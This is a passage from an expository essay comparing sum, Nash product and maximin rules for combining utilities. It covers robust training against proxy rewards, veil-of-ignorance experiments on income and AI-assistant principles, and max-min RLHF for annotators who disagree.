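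For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five reward models, which achieved a true return of 16.12, lower than both ORPO and max-min but higher than the reference policy. The ensemble used the mean, and its members shared their pretraining, the design that Eisenstein and colleagues had found weaker. The result is therefore weak evidence of how max-min training compares with a diverse ensemble or with an ensemble's minimum. The chatbot had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems, and they are not evidence that any developer trains such systems this way.

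### Choosing the correlation

The designer has to supply r, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies at nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and say that they kept the one with the best worst-case return. Max-min optimises that same measure, so this choice gives it an advantage when worst-case returns are compared. They chose ORPO's setting by its true return, which a real designer wouldn't know, and this gives ORPO an advantage when true returns are compared. With the tomatoes, the nine ORPO settings that correspond to the same values of r all had true returns below 1, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

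Selecting by the worst case has other drawbacks. A higher r leaves fewer candidates, so the same policy usually gets a better worst-case return. One tomato policy scored −1.34 with r = 0.1 and −0.27 with r = 0.9. In the insulin task, the rule selected r = 0.9, but the policy trained at 0.8 had a much better true return (−33,300 versus −48,200). The published choice for the tomatoes, 0.4, has the best true return of the nine but not the best worst-case return, so it doesn't seem to follow the stated rule.

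Max-min beat the reference policy's true return at only two of the nine values of r in the traffic task, three in the pandemic task, three in the insulin task and five in the tomato task. At r = 0.1, it did worse than the reference policy in all four tasks. In theory, a low correlation should keep the agent close to the reference policy, so these losses probably come from the training procedure rather than from caution.

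Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of cases for which people can supply the true reward. If a designer scores 100 cases and finds a correlation of 0.4, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for r runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. For the policy with m = 2 and χ² = 4.5, the guarantee is −0.25 at the lower end and +0.52 at the upper end. The guarantee is positive only if r exceeds one third. With an estimate of 0.4, she would need about 650 scored cases for the whole interval to lie above that value. She might do better to use that many true scores to improve the proxy.

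They also mention a more direct approach, training on the average of many sampled reward functions, but they didn't try it because reward functions with a chosen correlation are hard to sample in complex tasks. They did evaluate their finished traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled weighted sums at each level of correlation, and max-min had a higher average than ORPO over a wide range of levels. A policy trained well on that average should do at least as well on it, but the comparison didn't include one.

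## Which rule people prefer when the utilities belong to different people

The candidate reward functions in the last section were all guesses about a single true reward. The same rules can be applied to utilities that belong to different people, but the reasons for choosing a rule change. Taking the minimum over guesses is a way to be cautious, because it protects the chooser from being wrong about the goal, while taking it over people reflects a view about fairness, that whoever is worst off should have priority.

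Suppose A, B and C in the earlier table are groups of people who choose option P, which scores 16, 14 and −20. The first two groups could compensate the third, and if points can pass freely between people, everyone can end up with the average, 8.2. No such transfer is possible between hypotheses, because if C is correct, the 16 and the 14 never existed. However, evidence may show which hypothesis is right, while it can't settle a conflict between people who already know what they want.

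Rawls's theory contains both a minimum over people and a minimum over uncertain outcomes. The difference principle is a minimum over people, and *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* points out that Rawls did not require the people choosing it to use maximin as their rule for uncertain choices. Rawls favoured applying the principle to people's expectations rather than their final results, which differ when a coin toss decides who gets the kidney.

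### Choosing incomes behind a veil

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with students in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Warsaw. In most of them, a group of five discussed and could choose among four principles for distributing income: the highest average, the highest floor (the income of the worst-off person), the highest average above a floor the group set, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between the top and bottom incomes. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's principle, gave each member a random place in it, and paid them accordingly.

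Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about 78 per cent chose the highest average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest floor, the principle closest to Rawls's. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had tried to make the highest floor more attractive by having some groups practise on distributions with lower floors and higher ceilings, and by having others start with $40 each and share out reductions from that amount.

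Group members also agreed with each other surprisingly easily. When the rules required a unanimous decision, only seven groups failed to reach one, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters made them vote after five minutes. The groups agreed less about how high the floor should be. The mean floor was about $10,300 to $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, close to a poverty line of $10,000, but $19,700 in Warsaw.

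Participants expressed several motives in their discussions. One hoped to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Others worried that a high floor would discourage work, or that having no floor would lead to crime. Concerns about incentives and crime are good reasons to choose one income distribution over another, but they don't apply when the scores come from rival hypotheses.

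Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat the result as a defeat for both Rawls and Harsanyi. It is a clear defeat for the highest floor, but Harsanyi's case is different because he wanted to maximise average utility, and the groups were voting on average income. The three made-up distributions below each have five equally likely incomes, in thousands of dollars. The last column gives the certain income that would be as good as the distribution for someone who gains the same utility from every doubling of income.

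| Five incomes | Average | Lowest | Equally good certain income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 25, 10, 2 | **27.4** | 2 | 16.4 |
| 45, 32, 24, 16, 11 | 25.6 | 11 | **22.7** |
| 24, 20, 17, 15, 13 | 17.8 | **13** | 17.4 |

A group that sets a floor of $10,000 picks the second distribution, and so does a follower of Harsanyi who thinks an extra dollar matters less to richer people. We therefore can't tell from the vote whether people want a floor for its own sake or are averaging utilities that rise more slowly than income.

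Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared the choice to fire insurance. People insure a house because losing it would be a calamity, which is a different policy from making the worst outcome as good as possible. In the table, moving from the first distribution to the second raises the lowest income by $9,000 and lowers the average by $1,800. Moving from the second to the third raises the lowest income by only $2,000 and lowers the average by $7,800, so someone buying insurance would choose the second.

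### Why other experiments disagree

Later studies support Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding that few people choose the highest floor, though they differ on which rule people prefer instead. In *Decisions behind the veil*, Bruner added fair equality of opportunity, another of Rawls's principles, and tested whether people rank one principle strictly ahead of another. He found wide support for both utilitarianism and equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism ranked first. This is nearly the reverse of Rawls's order, which put equality of opportunity ahead of the distribution of income.

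*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, by Huang, Greene and Bazerman, reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made people more likely to give to the more effective charity and to save more lives in a medical dilemma. The medical result is weaker evidence against Rawls than it looks, because if a hospital can save either one patient or nine, someone dies either way and the worst-off person has the same score in both cases. Leximin, which breaks such ties, also saves the nine.

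Other studies found more support for the minimum. In the survey experiments of *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021), ordinary people who reasoned impartially endorsed the difference principle, but for reasons that matched neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* describes an experiment in which 68 people allocated harm, measured in seconds, either to one person or to a group. Choosing the group meant more total harm but less for the person who suffered most. Participants chose the group in 59 per cent of trials on average, and assigned it about 68 extra seconds of harm to spare the individual.

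Bruner and Lindauer, in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, call it a robust finding that the exact circumstances of choice affect which arrangement people endorse. The list of options is probably one of those circumstances. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered an obvious compromise, a high average with a guaranteed floor. The harm experiment offered only two options, the smallest total and the smallest individual burden. Many people who pick the minimum when given only two options might well prefer a floor if it were available.

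### Sum, product and minimum

The Nash product is another middle way, and Moore and colleagues tested it directly. They asked people to imagine that a health department wanted advice on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of equal size. In one example, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
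|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise. Other versions were about days of waiting, minutes of travel or extra years of life. Since lists of numbers are hard to compare, some people also saw a chart showing each proposal's sum as an area, some saw one showing its product as a volume, and some saw both.

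The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. Each scenario appeared in the four versions, and three people answered each version, giving 18 × 4 × 3 = 216 responses per chart condition. Another 132 responses per condition came from scenarios in which the two rules agreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
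|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

People strongly preferred the proposal favoured by the product rule, even when their chart represented the sum. Without a chart, only 42 per cent picked the proposal that both rules favoured, so many seem to have struggled with the numbers.

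Every outcome in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, and with only those three values the product ranks proposals exactly as leximin (the minimum with a rule for breaking ties) does. In the example above, proposal three also has the highest minimum. The responses in the table are therefore evidence against the sum, but we can't tell from them whether people prefer the product or leximin.

Moore and colleagues found a strong preference for the product over the minimum. The informative cases come from a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101. One proposal might score (10, 90, 90) and another (12, 15, 15). The first has the higher product, but the second has the higher minimum because it gives the worst-off group just two more points.

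They also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Wherever the two rules gave different answers, people preferred the product's. But when the weight on inequality was 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two rules gave the same answer in every scenario used, so a sum with a moderate inequality penalty explains those choices as well as the product does.

As with the income experiments, we don't know how people valued the outcomes. The product gives the same ranking as a sum of logarithms, so someone who averages utilities can still pick the proposal with the higher product if they think the first $51 off a medical bill matters far more than the next $50. The product also leaves out any money the groups already have. If we add 1,000 to every figure in the example to represent that money, proposal two has the higher product as well as the higher sum.

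The sample was narrow too. All the participants lived in the United States, did online tasks for pay and had passed a test on reading both kinds of chart. Only 646 of 3,239 candidates passed that test. People in other countries might judge the proposals differently.

In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people whether two outcomes that follow from Nash's theory of bargaining were moral. More than 80 per cent judged one outcome immoral, and a plurality judged the other immoral. Even the best available compromise can fail to seem right to people, perhaps because a bargain reflects what each side could get without one.

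In practice, the sum and the product usually give the same answer. Across three existing collections of moral judgements, Moore and colleagues found that the two rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, 3 of 291 and 89 of 12,600. All three rates are below 2 per cent, but they depend heavily on how one turns the judgements into numbers.

### A principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, some from much better positions than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or help the group collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players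 who were already well placed. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position.

The veil made people more likely to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, which had 890 participants, it multiplied the odds of helping by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their position had helped, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would have. The odds ratio was 2.2 in a version where participants steered a character through a virtual field in real time, and 9.3 in the first study, which was much smaller.

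Weidinger and colleagues then gave the participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again, focusing on people who would now lose by it. Among those who had chosen behind the veil in the second study, 66 per cent of the people who had helped the disadvantaged stood by their choice, compared with 29 per cent of the people who had maximised the harvest. Among those who had known their position from the start, the figures were 30 and 33 per cent. This may be the study's most useful finding, because a principle that people still accept when they lose by it is a better basis for a shared AI system than one they abandon.

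The experiment didn't include a floor or a product as options, so we can't tell from it whether people wanted the minimum or just something less lopsided than the maximum. The wording also seems to have mattered. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. That study had only 235 participants, but the first study found a large effect with 239. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may have caused part of that effect.

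### How much of the preference is insurance

Someone choosing behind a veil of ignorance can care about the worst position both because she might end up in it and because somebody certainly will. The first reason is insurance, and it could carry over to an agent that is unsure which hypothesis about a single goal is correct, since the agent risks doing badly by the correct one. The second reason is concern for other people. It doesn't carry over, because a mistaken hypothesis doesn't represent a person who could be badly off.

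In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2 per cent. These figures suggest that very little of the preference carries over, but the explanations may partly restate the choices, since participants gave them after choosing and a person who has just voted to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair.

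In another of their studies, they told 253 participants that the other players were computer programs, so there was nobody to treat fairly. The veil still made people more likely to help the disadvantaged positions, with an odds ratio of 4.5. Self-protection may explain this, but mentions of fairness again predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did, accounting for 29.8 per cent of the variation compared with 8.9 per cent. Some people apparently apply a habit of fairness even to programs. If so, they might also apply it to rival hypotheses, where it would be a mistake.

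Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch designed an experiment to separate the two motives. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, she reports that people chose more equal distributions behind the veil than when they knew their own position, though only a minority acted on maximin. Men wanted equality mostly as insurance, whereas women also valued it for its own sake. According to Weidinger and colleagues, her participants gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves. We should not carry that extra priority over to cases where the utilities belong to different hypotheses rather than different people.

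Asking impartial spectators, who have no stake in the result, also removes the insurance motive. *Comparison of Frames for Choosing a Social Welfare Function* compared spectators with people behind a veil in an American experiment on dividing consumer goods. Being behind the veil did not increase support for maximin, so the wish for insurance seems to have added little. However, the goods were minor, and few people insure against a poor choice of such goods.

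The best evidence for a link comes from an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues. As *Economics of the community mechanism* describes it, participants divided payoffs among three other people and also chose lotteries for themselves. Those who used maximin for others often picked the lottery with the best worst result, and those who favoured the largest total preferred riskier and more profitable lotteries. In both tasks, even participants who did not choose maximin tended to look at the lowest payoff. This suggests that people generally attend to the worst case but differ in how much weight they give it.

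So a designer may learn something about how cautious her users are from experiments on sharing, but she would learn more from a direct test with gambles. Even then, she couldn't tell from a person's dislike of a fair lottery how that person would feel about odds that nobody can justify. The chances are known when an experimenter assigns positions by a random draw, but the credences in candidate utility functions are often guesses.

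### Training one model for people who disagree

Developers of language models must combine different people's utilities whenever they train on human choices. The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), pools everyone's choices, fits one reward model to them and trains the language model to obtain a high reward. If people disagree, the reward model can fail to represent any of them.

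Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b nine times out of ten, and the other 40 per cent prefer b 99 times out of 100. In the pooled data, a wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 54.4 per cent

of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a reward gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. The same calculation for each group separately gives a gap of 2.20 in favour of a for the majority and 4.60 in favour of b for the minority. No single number can represent both. Worse, a population of people who were all nearly indifferent would produce the same 54.4 per cent, so the pooled comparisons contain no sign of the disagreement.

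The pooled reward is not the average of the two groups' utilities either. That average is 0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60, or about −0.52, which favours b, whereas the pooled model favours a. The reversal happens because a choice can't be more than certain. If the minority's preference for b became twice as strong, it would choose b 99.99 per cent of the time instead of 99, and the pooled figure would barely move. Someone who wants to maximise average welfare therefore can't assume that ordinary preference training does it. (The calculation assumes that the groups' units are comparable.)

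*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents an impossibility result for alignment with diverse preferences and proposes a max-min objective instead. In general, a developer who wants to maximise the lowest group score first needs a separate reward function for each group. She can fit these from records of who made which choices, either with known groups or by sorting annotators whose choices agree. She then seeks the language model π that maximises

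the smallest of J₁(π), J₂(π), …, Jₖ(π)

where Jᵢ(π) is the mean reward that group i gives to the model's answers. A simple procedure scores a batch of answers for every group, finds the group with the lowest mean and adjusts the model to raise that group's score. When another group falls to the bottom, training switches to that one.

In its small-scale test, *MaxMin-RLHF* trained a language model on a majority and a minority preference, one for positive sentiment and one for short answers. The trained model wrote answers that were highly positive and concise. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how much a majority would lose if the groups wanted incompatible things, because an answer can easily be both positive and short.

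To illustrate that loss, suppose the majority is 80 per cent of users and the model must choose one of three styles.

| Style | Majority | Minority | Average | Weighted Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | **8.2** | 6.3 | 1 |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | **7.3** | 5 |
| Third | 5.5 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | **5.5** |

Maximizing the average leaves the minority with a score of only 1. Maximizing the product raises that score to 5 and lowers the average by 0.8 points, which many people would think a good exchange. Maximizing the minimum gives each member of the minority one more point but takes 2.5 points from each member of the majority, a group four times as large. If the minority shrank to 1 per cent of users, the first style would have both the highest average and the highest product, but the third would still have the highest minimum.

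Because the minimum ignores group sizes, any set of users that the developer recognises as a separate group can decide the outcome if its scores are low enough. Groups also have a reason to understate their scores. If the majority in the table reported every score four points lower, its scores would be 6, 4 and 1.5, and the minimum would switch from the third style to the second, which the majority prefers. The problem remains even if groups are honest, because their choices between answers don't determine the zero point of their rewards.

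The choice of rule may matter less when people's wishes overlap. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on. According to Moore and colleagues, Bakker's team combined the individuals' predicted agreement using the sum, the product and the minimum. All three did better than a model that did not use individual preferences, and the differences between them were small.

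Developers can sometimes avoid the choice. If an answer affects only the person who asked for it, the model can use the first style for the majority and the third for the minority, so the groups get 10 and 6. Developers need a rule for combining people's utilities when everyone must share the same result, as with a city budget or the driving policy of autonomous cars.
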